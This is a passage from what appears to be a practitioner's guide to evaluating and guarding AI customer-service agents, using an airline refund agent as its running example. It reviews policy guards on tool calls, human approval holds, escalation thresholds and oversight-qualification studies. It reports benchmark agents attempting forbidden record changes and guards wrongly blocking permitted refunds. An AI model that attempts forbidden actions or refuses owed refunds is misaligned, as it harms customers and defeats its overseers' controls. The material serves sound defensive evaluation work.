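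Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the share of requests that are legitimate, which is about half in the benchmark. At those rates, the code would lower an airline's overall success rate from 47.6% to 28.8% if nine in ten requests were legitimate, but raise it from 82.2% to 89.3% if only one in ten were. Testers should report the two rates separately so that each deployer can weight them by its own mix of requests and by how serious each kind of mistake is.

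### Who decides what the right answer is

All these scores depend on somebody knowing the right answer. In the basic economy case, the benchmark's creators expected a refusal, Anthropic's announcement called the workaround legitimate, and there was no real airline to settle the matter. In a real deployment, the person responsible for the refund policy should decide what it means. That person should not be the agent's developer, who would benefit from a generous reading, or a tester who has already seen the agent's answers. Lawyers should decide the points that depend on law.

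The reviewers of CXBench's rules resolved their disagreements through discussion and a vote. Experts often find through discussion that they had assumed different facts, and the tester can then add the missing fact to the case. A vote is less informative, because a two-to-one decision looks the same as a unanimous one in the answer key. Suppose three experts independently answer 100 refund cases, agree on 80 and split on 20. If the agent matches all three on 76 of the 80 and the majority on 10 of the 20, it scores 86%. But it was right in 95% of the clear cases, and in the 10 disputed cases marked wrong, it may have agreed with a competent expert who was outvoted.

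The airline should report the disputed cases separately and use them to improve the policy. If a clearer rule brings the experts into agreement, the case can return to the main test with a firm answer. If they still disagree, the airline can accept any response that at least one expert can justify from the policy text, or require the agent to pass the case to an employee. The airline should also record which version of the policy each answer is based on, so that correct refunds aren't marked as failures when the fee changes.

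## Permissions and checks outside the model

An agent may stay within a refund limit because it follows its instructions or because the refund tool rejects larger refunds, and the payment records don't show which. An evaluation should therefore report both how often the agent attempts a forbidden action and how often one takes effect.

Suppose one version of the refund agent attempts two forbidden refunds a month, and its guard misses half of them. Another version attempts 100, and its guard misses 1%. Each pays out one forbidden refund a month. If a faulty update switches the guard off, the first version will pay two a month and the second 100. This difference would not show up in a count of completed refunds, and a count of attempts would make the second version look 50 times as harmful even though both currently pay out the same number.

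*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns a written policy into fixed rules and checks every tool call against them. Yu, Kim and Choi work at Corners, a company that has not released the code. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, an unguarded agent broke the coded rules in 66.3% of the calls it made to change a record, or 36.8% if one "yes" from the customer may cover several changes. With the rules enforced, the figure was 2.6%. The program also refused 226 attempts, which appear only in its own log, so most of the improvement came from the refusals rather than from a more careful agent.

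Counting a guard's refusals can also overstate the harm it prevents. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on τ²-bench with and without a guard. The guard stopped 1,702 calls across two sets of runs, but in the unguarded set the team found only 33 forbidden calls that had certainly changed a record. Almost a third of the stopped calls were invalid, mostly because the agent tried to operate the customer's phone itself.

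### A $450 refund

Omar Haddad cancels a $490 flexible ticket two days before departure, so the airline owes him $450 after the $40 fee. The refund agent may pay at most $300 on its own.

The agent signs in to the airline's systems under its own account. If it used an employee's account, the airline could not tell from the log which of them made a payment, or cut off the agent without locking out the employee. In *CAGE-1*, a framework for assessing company agents, Sure (2026) also warns against treating user and agent access as interchangeable. According to Code Partners' *When AI Starts Acting*, a consultancy's commentary, Singapore's governance framework calls for each agent to have a unique identity tied to a human supervisor.

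The account carries only the permissions the job needs. Security engineers call this long-standing principle least privilege. Singapore's framework recommends it for both tools and data, according to Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI*. The refund agent can look up bookings, search articles and request refunds, but it cannot open crew records or change a customer's payment card. These restrictions limit the damage from mistakes, but they don't make the agent better at following rules. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents the same policy with and without role-based access limits, and found that the limits alone did not help them carry out an easy policy.

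After Haddad passes the identity check, the booking system gives the agent a temporary permission that covers only his bookings. If the agent gets one character of his reference wrong, it receives an error instead of a stranger's itinerary. The booking system must base this permission on the result of the check itself, because the agent might wrongly claim that the customer passed. Such limits matter in practice, since 268 of the calls that Sankar and colleagues' guard stopped concerned something that did not belong to the customer.

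The agent then calls the refund tool to pay $450. Before the tool runs, a guard looks up the booking and confirms that it is Haddad's, that the ticket is flexible, that he cancelled in time, that $450 is the right amount and that he agreed to it. The form of each check matters when data is missing. If the booking record has no ticket type, a rule that blocks refunds on nonrefundable tickets would let this refund through, because nothing marks the ticket as nonrefundable. A rule that allows refunds only on refundable tickets would stop it. Yu, Kim and Choi prefer the second form for rules about confirmation and authorisation.

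Finally, the guard adds the $450 to any earlier refunds on the booking and finds that the total exceeds $300. It holds the payment and asks an employee to approve it. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which the agent pauses before a sensitive tool call until somebody approves. The approval should cover one payment of $450 on this booking. Sankar and colleagues likewise limit a customer's confirmation to one exact action and have it expire after use. If the payment fails and the agent tries again with a different amount, it needs a new approval. A log entry would not replace the hold because, as Sure points out, logs can show what happened without showing that a control worked.

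### From written rules to code

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes how ToolGuard, the IBM program mentioned earlier, automates much of the work of writing these checks. A language model first matches each passage of the policy to the tools it governs and writes examples of permitted and forbidden requests. ToolGuard then turns the examples into tests and writes the guard code, revising it until the code passes or the attempts run out. A specialist can review both the matched passages and the code. In use, the code runs just before the tool. If it finds a violation, it stops the call and reports the violated rule to the agent.

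The team tried ToolGuard on 22 airline tasks from τ-bench in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The agent's success rate rose from 45.0% to 68.5%, and its pass^10 from 22.7% to 50.0%. Showing the agent the policy again before every action, without blocking anything, raised pass^10 only to 27.3%. The test left out requests that the agent should grant. A later study, described in the previous section, found that ToolGuard's code did harm on those requests.

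How much such code can check depends on what data it can read. Kang and colleagues sorted the rules in τ²-bench by the evidence each one needs. A program could check 14 of the 43 airline rules, such as a limit of five passengers, from the contents of the tool call alone, but only one of the 50 telecom rules and none of the 28 retail rules. The others depend on database records, the conversation or both. Zwerdling and colleagues describe guards that can read all of these, but *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that ToolGuard's generated guards have no access to the chat history. Without it, a guard can't check whether Haddad agreed to lose the $40.

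### PolicyGuide and whole workflows

A guard with complete information can still act too late, because an agent can break a procedure without making a tool call that the guard could stop. In the telecom tasks, for example, an agent does this if it tells the customer to reset his network settings before diagnosing the fault.

Kang and colleagues state this as a theorem. A first deviation is the step at which a conversation leaves every permitted path through the procedure. Let *D* be the set of all possible first deviations, and *C* the set of those that a checker examines before they happen. A perfect checker that can block whatever it examines keeps every conversation on a permitted path if and only if *C* = *D*. If a first deviation is not in *C*, the agent can take that step, and blocking a later one will not undo it. A guard on tool calls covers only first deviations that are guarded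 calls.

PolicyGuide, which the team published in August 2026, checks progress through the whole procedure. Before deployment, GPT-5.4 turns the policy and the list of tools into a flowchart. Its steps include things the customer must say, facts the agent must look up and points at which the agent may change a record. Software checks the chart for errors such as unreachable steps, and the researchers also compared each chart with the policy by hand. During a conversation, a second model, the verifier, runs before the agent answers each customer message:

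1. It lists the customer's open requests and matches them with those it has already been tracking.
2. For each request, it starts at the last recorded step, or at the beginning if the request is new.
3. It moves forward while the conversation and tool results show that the current step is complete, and picks the branch that fits the facts.
4. It stops at the first incomplete step and writes an instruction for completing it.
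5. It combines the instructions for all the requests and passes them to the agent, while ordinary code saves the positions.

If Haddad also asks about a bag on another flight, PolicyGuide tracks its position in each request separately. It might prompt the agent to explain the $40 refund fee and ask for the second booking reference. The verifier accepts facts about eligibility only from tool results, so Haddad saying his ticket is flexible would not complete a step.

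If the agent tries to change a record too early, the system removes the call and the verifier sends a correction. The tested version is closer to advice than to enforcement, because it doesn't stop every unauthorised change and the conversation continues without the verifier if it fails. *STAGE* (2026) gives the model less freedom by having a coordinating program run the procedure and call the model only for individual tasks.

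Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuide with an unguarded agent, with ToolGuard and with PolicyGuard, their own earlier system. PolicyGuard's verifier reads the whole conversation but runs only when the agent tries to change a record. All the agents used GPT-5.4, and the table gives pass^4.

| Domain | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide | PolicyGuide's gain over no guard, in points (95% interval) |
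|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 52.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% | 16.0 (2.0 to 30.0) |
| Retail | 59.6% | Not tested | 60.5% | 61.4% | 1.8 (−7.0 to 10.5) |
| Telecom | 19.3% | Not tested | 20.2% | 61.4% | 42.1 (31.6 to 52.6) |

The large gain is in telecom, where more than half the rules require steps in a fixed order. In retail, the gain could easily be due to chance. On the airline tasks, PolicyGuide beat the unguarded agent, but its four-point lead over PolicyGuard has an interval from −8 to 16, so these results don't show that guiding the workflow is better than checking single actions. The refund agent's rules resemble the airline's in that most require facts to be established before a single payment, so a good guard on the refund tool may be enough.

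PolicyGuide's flowchart and separate verifier both contributed to the telecom result. On a smaller set of 40 tasks, pass^4 was 25.0% for the agent alone, 32.5% when the agent had the flowchart in its instructions, 35.0% when a separate verifier used the plain policy text, and 67.5% when the verifier used the flowchart. PolicyGuide also improved the order of steps. With it, the agent got both the outcome and the procedure right in 56.2% of runs on these tasks, compared with 17.5% without it.

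ToolGuard has practical advantages over PolicyGuide. Its finished checks are readable code that gives the same answer every time. PolicyGuide relies on a model's judgement in every conversation. It costs about $0.40 per airline conversation and made simulated airline conversations take almost six times as long. At that rate, the verifier would cost $4,000 a month for the refund agent's 10,000 monthly conversations. It is also unclear how much the results depend on the particular flowcharts, since GPT-5.4 wrote only one for each domain.

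### Testing a guard directly

A tester can check a guard without running the agent by sending it tool calls for which the correct decision is already known. For the refund guard, these could include refunds of $300 and $301, a $200 refund on a booking already refunded $150, a refund on a record with no ticket type, and an approved $450 refund. The test must include some permitted calls, because a guard that blocked everything would pass a test made up only of forbidden calls.

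The tester then calculates the miss rate, which is the share of forbidden actions that the guard allows, and the false-block rate, which is the share of permitted actions that it stops. Repeating a call adds no information when the guard is fixed code, so testing more varied cases is more useful. A guard that uses a language model needs both varied cases and repeated runs.

Zwerdling and colleagues tested their generated guards with 61 handwritten cases, 25 permitted and 36 forbidden. Averaged across the tools, the best code passed 82% of cases when people had matched the rules to the tools and 75% when a model had done so. For one tool, it passed only 54%. The guards failed permitted cases more often than forbidden ones, a tendency towards false blocks that a single pass rate would not show. The team attributes this to faulty code that stopped before it could approve anything.

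Yu, Kim and Choi measured misses, the forbidden calls that a guard lets through, on calls that an unguarded agent had made, using a second, handwritten set of rules as the answer key. Their compiled rules blocked 228 of the 234 forbidden airline calls, a miss rate of 2.6%, but only 153 of the 190 forbidden retail calls, a miss rate of 19.5%. Comparison with the key showed no false blocks among the airline calls, but there were some, because both sets of rules blocked all changes to basic economy bookings, including cabin changes that the policy allows. The team found at least four false blocks when it had another model review a sample against the full policy and then checked the disputed cases. The person who writes the answer key should therefore work from the policy and not from the guard's rules.

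Testers can also find false blocks by running the guard on recorded tool calls from successful conversations and looking for rules that would have refused most of them. The telecom policy tells agents to check that a bill is overdue before they send a payment request. NOMOS reversed the condition and produced a rule that blocked payment requests when the bill was overdue, the only time they should be sent. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. In retail, an early draft of another rule blocked every tool until the agent had verified the customer, including the two tools needed for verification.

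### When most blocks are wrong

As with the LLM judge in the earlier example, most of a guard's blocks can be mistakes even when its error rates are low, if forbidden actions are rare. Suppose the refund agent attempts 1,000 actions, 20 of them forbidden, and the guard blocks 90% of the forbidden actions and 5% of the permitted ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 18 | 2 | 20 |
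| Good actions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All actions | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 blocks are right, or about 27%. In general, if a share *p* of actions is bad, and the guard catches a share *c* of those and blocks a share *f* of the good ones, the share of blocks that are right is

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Catching every bad action would raise the share of blocks that are correct only to 29%, while cutting the false-block rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to about 65%. This share also depends heavily on the mix of test cases. If half the actions in a test were bad, the same guard would be right in about 95% of its blocks. The miss rate and the false-block rate carry over to real use better, as long as the test cases are about as difficult as real ones.

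Whether 49 false blocks are acceptable depends on what happens after a refund is blocked. Suppose an employee reviews every blocked refund at $5 each, and the average bad refund is $200. The reviews cost $335 and, if the employee decides correctly, the guard saves $3,600. If the agent instead tells all 67 customers that they can't have a refund, 49 of them lose money that the airline owes them, and the airline's accounts would show those wrong refusals as savings.

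A guard can also help the agent recover from a refusal by returning the violated rule and a hint. In tests by Sankar and colleagues, four of the five models completed more tasks with this explanation than after a bare refusal. Average success was 70.9% with the explanation, 68.9% without it, and 72.7% with no guard.

### What guards leave out

Some rules need judgement. A program can compare $450 with a fare table, but it can't easily decide whether the agent explained the fee clearly or whether a doctor's note is good enough evidence of illness. Other rules never become code. NOMOS drew rules from six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve retail sections, and the deployer gets no warning when a clause goes unenforced. Sankar and colleagues' guard blocked every call that its rules forbade, yet an LLM judge still found policy violations in 6.5% of conversations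 when the guard also explained its refusals, down from 9.7% without a guard. The judge makes mistakes, but it also considered rules that weren't in the code, whereas the guard's result covers only the coded rules.

A guard on tool calls also can't detect a missing action, as Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge. If the agent never requests Haddad's $450 refund, the guard has nothing to check. The airline has to look for such cases separately, for example by listing cancelled flexible tickets with no refund.

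Steps that are each permitted can together cause a loss. Suppose the airline cancels a flight and the refund agent correctly repays the fare. A rebooking agent, using a record that doesn't show the refund, then gives the same passenger a free seat on the next flight. Each guard approves its own step, but the airline has compensated the passenger twice. Sankar and colleagues' rules can refer to earlier events, such as a previous payment on the same account, but this works only if the guard has access to those events. Here, both guards would need to read a shared record of what the passenger has already received.

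Guards also go out of date. If the airline raises its cancellation fee from $40 to $50, Haddad's refund should be $440. A guard that still uses the old fee will block the correct $440 and allow $450, so the outdated fee causes both a false block and a miss. Having the guard read the fee from the airline's fare table would prevent this error. But a change in the rule itself, such as a new exemption for medical cancellations, requires new code and new test cases. Rerunning the old tests would not reveal the problem, because their expected answers would also be out of date.

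## When the agent should hand a case to a person

Escalation means passing a decision or a whole case from the agent to a person. When a guard stops a refund, for example, an employee has to decide what happens next. Other cases need a person even though no tool call breaks a rule, and the agent or the software around it has to detect them. Escalation is easy to confuse with three other actions in which the agent also stops before finishing the task alone.

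| Move | Example | Who decides next |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Two policy pages disagree about Maria Lind's discounted ticket, so the agent passes her case on | An employee |
| Refusal | A customer wants money back for a nonrefundable ticket, and the agent explains why the rules forbid it | Nobody, because the agent has decided |
| Question to the customer | Lind has two bookings, and the agent asks which one she wants to cancel | The agent, once she has answered |
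| Request for approval | The agent has worked out that Omar Haddad is owed $450 and asks an employee to permit the payment | An employee decides on the payment, and the agent keeps the case |

A tester who confuses refusing, escalating and asking the customer for information will misread the results. If the policy doesn't settle a case and the agent refuses, it has failed to escalate, even if the refusal sounds firm and polite. If the agent escalates because it lacks a booking reference, it wastes an employee's time on a question that only the customer can answer.

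### What should trigger an escalation

| Trigger | Example for the refund agent | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Any refund request that involves a death | Ordinary software or the agent |
| Uncertainty | The policy doesn't say which departure time counts for a delayed flight | The agent's stated confidence, or a second model |
| High stakes or irreversibility | Cancelling a seat on a full flight, which the airline could not give back | A list of such actions in the software |
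| Unusual behaviour | One card receives refunds for six bookings in a day, or the agent calls the same tool ten times | Monitoring software outside the model |
| Customer's request | "Let me talk to a person" | A button, and the agent for requests in free text |
| Vulnerable customer | A passenger writes that her insulin is in the lost bag | The agent, or a question put to every customer |

Researchers have studied uncertainty more than any other trigger, but it works only if the agent has some sign that it may be wrong. An agent that has read last year's fee article has no reason to doubt its answer, so the airline needs other triggers. Two apply even when the agent would have decided correctly. A customer may ask for a person for her own reasons, and the passenger without insulin needs somebody who can phone the baggage desk.

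Fixed rules can also identify conversations that aren't making progress. Ireland's Centre for Excellence in Universal Design advises that telephone menus transfer callers to an employee if they have heard the options twice without making a recognised choice. The software company Salesforce lets deployers set its agent to offer a handoff to a person after a fixed period without a solution, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*.

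Vulnerability is the hardest of the six to detect. An agent that looked for it in customers' histories would read far more than the task requires, and one that guessed from age or spelling would insult people who only wanted a quick refund. The airline can largely avoid these problems by escalating certain subjects, such as medical needs and bereavement, no matter who raises them.

### The threshold for uncertain cases

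For an uncertain case, the airline can compare the expected cost of letting the agent decide with the expected cost of asking an employee. Let *p* be the probability that the agent gets the case wrong, *q* the probability that the employee does, *L* the loss from a wrong decision and *c* the cost of the employee's time. The agent should escalate when

*pL* > *c* + *qL*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*L* + *q*.

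Suppose a wrong decision costs $150, a review costs $6 and employees err in 1% of cases. The agent should escalate when its chance of being wrong is above 6/150 + 0.01, or 5%. If that chance is 10%, keeping the case costs $15 on average and escalating it costs $7.50. If it is 3%, keeping the case costs $4.50, which is less than the $7.50 for escalating.

The threshold falls as the loss grows, from 31% for a $20 mistake to 2% for a $600 one and 1.1% for a $6,000 one. Escalation never pays for mistakes that cost less than about $6, because the review costs more than the mistake. A single confidence threshold for every refund would therefore send employees too many small cases and too few large ones.

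The airline also has to estimate *q* from the cases that employees would receive, which are likely to be harder than average because the agent has kept the easy ones. If employees get 8% of the escalated cases wrong, the threshold for a $150 loss rises from 5% to 12%. The formula assumes a rate at which reviewers catch the agent's mistakes, but that rate has to be measured.

### Poor calibration and losses without a price

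An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the refund agent reports 98% confidence in each of 1,000 refunds, but only 90% of them are correct. It handles them all itself, since a 2% chance of error is below the threshold. Each refund costs $15 in expected losses instead of the $7.50 it would cost to escalate, so the airline loses $7,500 more than if the agent had escalated them all. An underconfident agent fills the employees' queue with cases it would have got right.

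The airline can correct this kind of error without changing the agent. It groups test cases by the agent's stated confidence, measures the error rate in each group, and escalates cases in any group where the rate exceeds 5%. It should check each group separately because the average error across the cases the agent keeps can be low even when one group exceeds 5%. The correction fails when confidence barely predicts accuracy. If the agent is wrong in 8% of cases whether it claims 80% or 99% certainty, no confidence threshold can separate its good decisions from its bad ones.

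Some losses also have no obvious price, unlike a wrong refund. The agent might disclose a woman's itinerary to a violent former partner, or make a passenger miss his father's funeral. If the airline assigned such harms a very large *L*, a small change in that invented number would decide many cases. It is clearer to escalate these cases by rule, or to set a maximum probability for the harm and test whether the system stays below it.

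However large the loss, the threshold never falls below the employee's error rate. If employees err in 1% of cases and the agent in 0.5%, the formula leaves every case with the agent. That is right if only the number of errors matters. An airline may still prefer a person for serious decisions, because one fault in the agent can repeat in every similar case before anyone notices, while employees tend to make different mistakes.

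### Missed and needless escalations

An agent can make a missed escalation, where it keeps a case that should have gone to a person, or a needless escalation, where it passes on a case it should have handled. The share of conversations it escalates doesn't measure how often it makes either mistake. Suppose 1,000 of the airline's 10,000 monthly conversations need a person, and two versions of the agent each escalate 12%.

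| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed a person, escalated | 950 | 300 |
| Needed a person, kept (missed) | 50 | 700 |
| Did not need a person, escalated (needless) | 250 | 900 |
| Did not need a person, kept | 8,750 | 8,100 |
| Escalation rate | 12% | 12% |

The first version misses 5% of the cases that need a person, and the second misses 70%. The tester should judge each case by what the agent could have known at the time, so an agent that guesses correctly between two conflicting pages has still missed an escalation.

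Employees see the needless escalations because those cases reach them, but somebody has to read conversations the agent handled itself to find the missed ones. A random sample of 200 would contain about 16 missed escalations from the second version but only one from the first, so the airline would need a much larger sample to measure a good agent's miss rate accurately. It can also add test cases known to need a person, such as the conflicting pages, and count how many the agent escalates.

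The escalation rate is still useful for planning staff. If the agent escalates 12% of 10,000 conversations a month and each escalation takes six minutes, employees need 120 hours a month to handle them. With the second version of the agent, 90 of those hours would go to needless escalations.

A monthly total is also a reliable guide only if the work arrives evenly. If a storm grounds the fleet and 400 of the 1,200 cases arrive on one day, they take 40 hours, a full shift for five people. With fewer employees, customers wait, and the airline should include that wait in the cost of escalation. If it raises the cost from $6 to $15, the threshold for a $150 loss rises from 5% to 11%. The airline could then let the agent handle more of the small cases that day, but it should not apply the higher threshold to the passenger without insulin.

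### READY: choosing a threshold and testing it on new cases

Instead of assuming error rates, an airline can measure them and choose its threshold from the results. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, describe a procedure for this. READY stands for "Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment", and most of the team work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models. The procedure evaluates the agent together with an oversight policy, a rule that determines which results a person reviews. In its simplest form, the agent finishes each case and states its confidence, and a reviewer takes every case below a threshold:

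1. The agent completes each test case once, and the testers record its confidence and whether it was right.
2. They split the cases at random into a development half and a qualification half.
3. On the development half, they estimate the reliability of the agent and reviewers together at each possible threshold.
4. They choose the threshold that needs the least review while beating the required reliability by a safety margin.
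5. They freeze this threshold and apply it to the qualification half. The policy qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability meets the requirement.

If the agent keeps a share *k* of cases and gets a share *a* of those right, and reviewers resolve a share *h* of the rest correctly, the combined reliability is

*R* = *ka* + (1 − *k*)*h*.

The second half of the cases matters because the threshold that looks best among many does so partly by luck. The safety margin of five percentage points helps with the same problem. Across a range of targets, 95% of the chosen policies qualified with the margin, and only 46% without it.

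Chatrath and colleagues applied the procedure to 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audit cases. In each case, the agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It can answer yes, no, or one of two forms of "cannot be determined". A correct "cannot be determined" counts as a success, not an escalation, because the record doesn't settle the question. The table shows five of the systems at a required reliability of 76%.

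| System | Accuracy alone | Cases sent to review | Estimated reliability with review | Lower bound | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with every case reviewed |

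Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more review because its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well. Based on the published figures, the answers Sonnet 5 did not send to a reviewer were right about 84% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, so the team had few thresholds to choose from, and the only one that met the target with the margin sent every answer to a reviewer.

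Confidence was a weak signal of whether an answer was right for all 16 systems. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence 56% to 71% of the time, depending on the system and counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. Confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better in the more accurate systems, so a deployer can't infer from a high benchmark score that an agent will ask for help when it should.

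The results depend heavily on the team's assumption that reviewers would resolve 90% of the escalated cases correctly. Nobody reviewed those cases. The team calculated that Sonnet 5's policy would still qualify if reviewers were right at least 68% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Luna's would need at least 89%. The 90% assumption also caps the combined reliability at 90%.

The required 76% is also low, barely above what the best systems achieved with no review. At a requirement of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to a person. Comparisons at a single target can mislead. Qwen 3.7 Plus ranked its answers better than MiniMax M3 and was equally accurate, but it had to send 61.9% of cases to a person, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax M3, because its nearest available threshold overshot the target. Sonnet 5's advantage over GPT-5.4 is more convincing because Sonnet 5 needed less review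 and was more reliable.

For a refund agent, the larger gap is that the study covers only reviews of finished work. An agent in a chat often has to escalate halfway through, and the employee then changes the rest of the conversation. Testers can't replay saved runs to find out what would have happened, so they have to test each candidate policy in new runs. Chatrath and colleagues leave large tests of this kind to future work.

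### Limiting errors in the work that nobody checks

READY's measure combines the cases that people review with those they don't, so an airline with excellent reviewers could meet its target even if the agent made many mistakes in the cases it kept. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) instead limits the error rate among the unreviewed results.

The method applies to a workflow in which one model writes an answer and a second model, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 1 and gives feedback. The first model can revise its answer several times. A release rule sets the score an answer must reach and the number of attempts allowed. If no attempt reaches that score, the task goes to an expert.

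Before deployment, the workflow runs on pilot tasks, each with a randomly chosen score threshold, and experts grade the answers that would have been released. For each candidate rule, a statistical test estimates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were at the limit. The method approves only rules with strong evidence that their error rate is within the limit, then picks the one that automates the most work. If it approves none, experts handle everything. With a chosen probability, such as 90%, the selected rule is guaranteed to keep the error rate among released answers within the limit for tasks like those in the pilot.

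The tests are strict because trying more rules makes it more likely that a bad one will look good by luck. Cho and Sun compared 30 rules with a 5% error limit, each combining one of three thresholds with a maximum of one to ten attempts. For a rule that allowed all ten attempts, 88 released answers would be enough for approval if none contained an error, and more would be needed if any did.

An experiment applied the method to 8,495 questions about financial reports, with 1,000 set aside for the final test. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers and GPT-6 Luna scored them. Averaged over 30 calibrations for each number of expert evaluations, the method automated 2.50% of the test questions with 1,000 evaluations and 24.17% with 5,000. The error rate among released answers was about 1.2% throughout.

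One rule released any answer that got a perfect score within ten attempts. The method approved this rule in only 3 of 30 calibrations with 1,000 evaluations, but in 29 of 30 with 5,000. The models stayed the same, so the rise came from better evidence. When approved, the rule automated 25% of the questions. Otherwise, every question went to the experts.

Cho and Sun compared this with rules that released an answer after several high scores in a row, without any expert evaluation. With minimum scores of 0.90 or 0.95, these rules automated 77–87% of questions but had error rates of 5.7–8.2%. Requiring several perfect scores in a row kept errors within the limit but automated at most 1.3% of questions. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because a deployer who guessed that one perfect score was enough would have released answers to the same 25% of questions. The expert evaluations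 gave grounds for trusting that rule. The candidate rules included none with a minimum score between 0.95 and 1.00.

On 1,676 harder questions, more attempts could make the released answers worse. With a minimum score of 0.90, 13.5% of the answers that passed on the first attempt were wrong, compared with 24.7% of those that passed later. An airline that lets its agent revise a decision until an automatic checker accepts it could have the same problem. The perfect-score rule had an error rate of 1.5% on these questions, but with a 5% limit and 800 evaluations, the method never approved it. With a 10% limit, the method approved it in 22 of 30 calibrations.

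The number of evaluations needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the limit, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. In a simulation, a gap of five percentage points required 600 evaluations and a gap of one point required 16,300. Cho and Sun prove that no method can avoid this growth. A very strict limit for the refund agent would therefore take many evaluations to verify, even if the agent meets it. The simulation figures come from a benchmark with answer keys, which the researchers corrected partly with an AI tool, and refund disputes have less clear-cut answers.

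### Containment as a target

Companies often judge a service agent by its containment rate, the share of conversations that end without reaching a human employee. They like a high rate because each contained conversation saves staff time, but the rate also counts conversations in which the customer got a wrong answer, gave up, or closed the chat and telephoned instead.

Suppose the refund agent escalates 12% of its 10,000 conversations, so its containment rate is 88%. In the 8,800 contained conversations, the agent solves the customer's problem in 6,600, the customer gives up in 1,200, and the agent makes a wrong decision in 1,000. The agent has solved 66% of all cases. If the airline hides the button for reaching a person and 500 more customers give up, containment rises to 93% while the number of cases the agent solves stays the same.

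Resolution rates also vary widely between tasks. According to Under30CEO's *AI Customer Service Rules*, New York City's consumer agency cited older research by the consultancy Gartner in which chatbots resolved 58% of returns or cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. Current agents may do better. But if a company's agent resolved 17% of billing disputes and the company reported 80% containment for them, most of the contained disputes would be unresolved.

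Commonwealth Bank of Australia misjudged how much work its voice bot would leave for staff. In July 2025, it announced 45 job cuts, saying that the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime to cope. In August, the bank reversed the cuts and apologised, conceding that its assessment had not considered all relevant business factors. The case shows why a company should measure the work that remains, including repeat calls, before it removes the people who do it. It does not prove that the bot failed, because calls can rise for unrelated reasons.

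If the airline tracks containment, it should report it alongside the share of problems solved, the share of customers who return with the same problem within a week, and the number of missed escalations. It should not reward managers or suppliers for containment alone. An agent that follows the threshold above will sometimes escalate more after an improvement, because it identifies more of the cases it can't handle.

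### What a good handoff carries

The handoff is the transfer itself, including the information that reaches the person. An agent can escalate the right case at the right time and still fail the customer if the employee has to start again. For a conflict between two policy pages, the refund agent's note might read:

> Maria Lind, whose identity has been verified, wants to cancel a flexible ticket she bought with a discount code. She departs in 50 hours. Under the fare page, she would get a $220 refund, but under the promotions page she would get none. I haven't cancelled or paid anything. I told her an employee would decide today. I need a decision on which page applies.

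The note separates what the agent verified from what remains open, and lists what the agent has already done and promised. Without the line about payments, the employee might refund Lind a second time, and without the deadline, her case might wait until she could no longer cancel. The note should also mark any claim that comes only from the customer, so that the employee doesn't mistake it for a verified fact.

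The employee also needs a link to the conversation and the two pages, because a summary can omit an important detail or repeat the agent's mistake. Data minimisation still applies, so the note should leave out Lind's past trips. The note also shouldn't reach the customer, as one did in the Singapore and Korea evaluation.

The customer should not have to repeat herself. For telephone transfers, the Centre for Excellence in Universal Design likewise recommends that the system pass on a name or contact details the caller has already supplied. Commercial products now support this. PYMNTS reports that Salesforce's system lets the employee open the same console the agent used, and that Genesys's can pass on the full history. A long history is less helpful, because an employee with six minutes can't read forty messages.

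A tester can measure handoff quality by giving employees only the note and its links and asking them to decide the case. The tester can then record how often they decide correctly, how long they take and how often they ask for something the customer has already provided. The test should include times when no employee is available, because promising a transfer that can't happen leaves the customer worse off.

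### The right to reach a person

Customers complained about automated service long before language models. A survey in 2009 and 2010 for the standards organisation ISO recorded complaints about phone systems that put callers in a loop. Lawmakers have begun to require access to a person by law. Under such laws, an agent must hand over the case when the customer asks for a person, whatever its confidence score.

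On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule for automated customer service, including phone menus and chatbots that don't use AI. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) sets out its three prohibitions. A company may not:

- fail to disclose promptly that the customer is dealing with an automated system;
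- claim to offer customer service while "repeatedly and unreasonably" sending people to menus that don't address their question, or giving them irrelevant or wrong information;
- fail to provide "a single-step transfer mechanism" to a person or, if nobody is available, instructions for reaching one.

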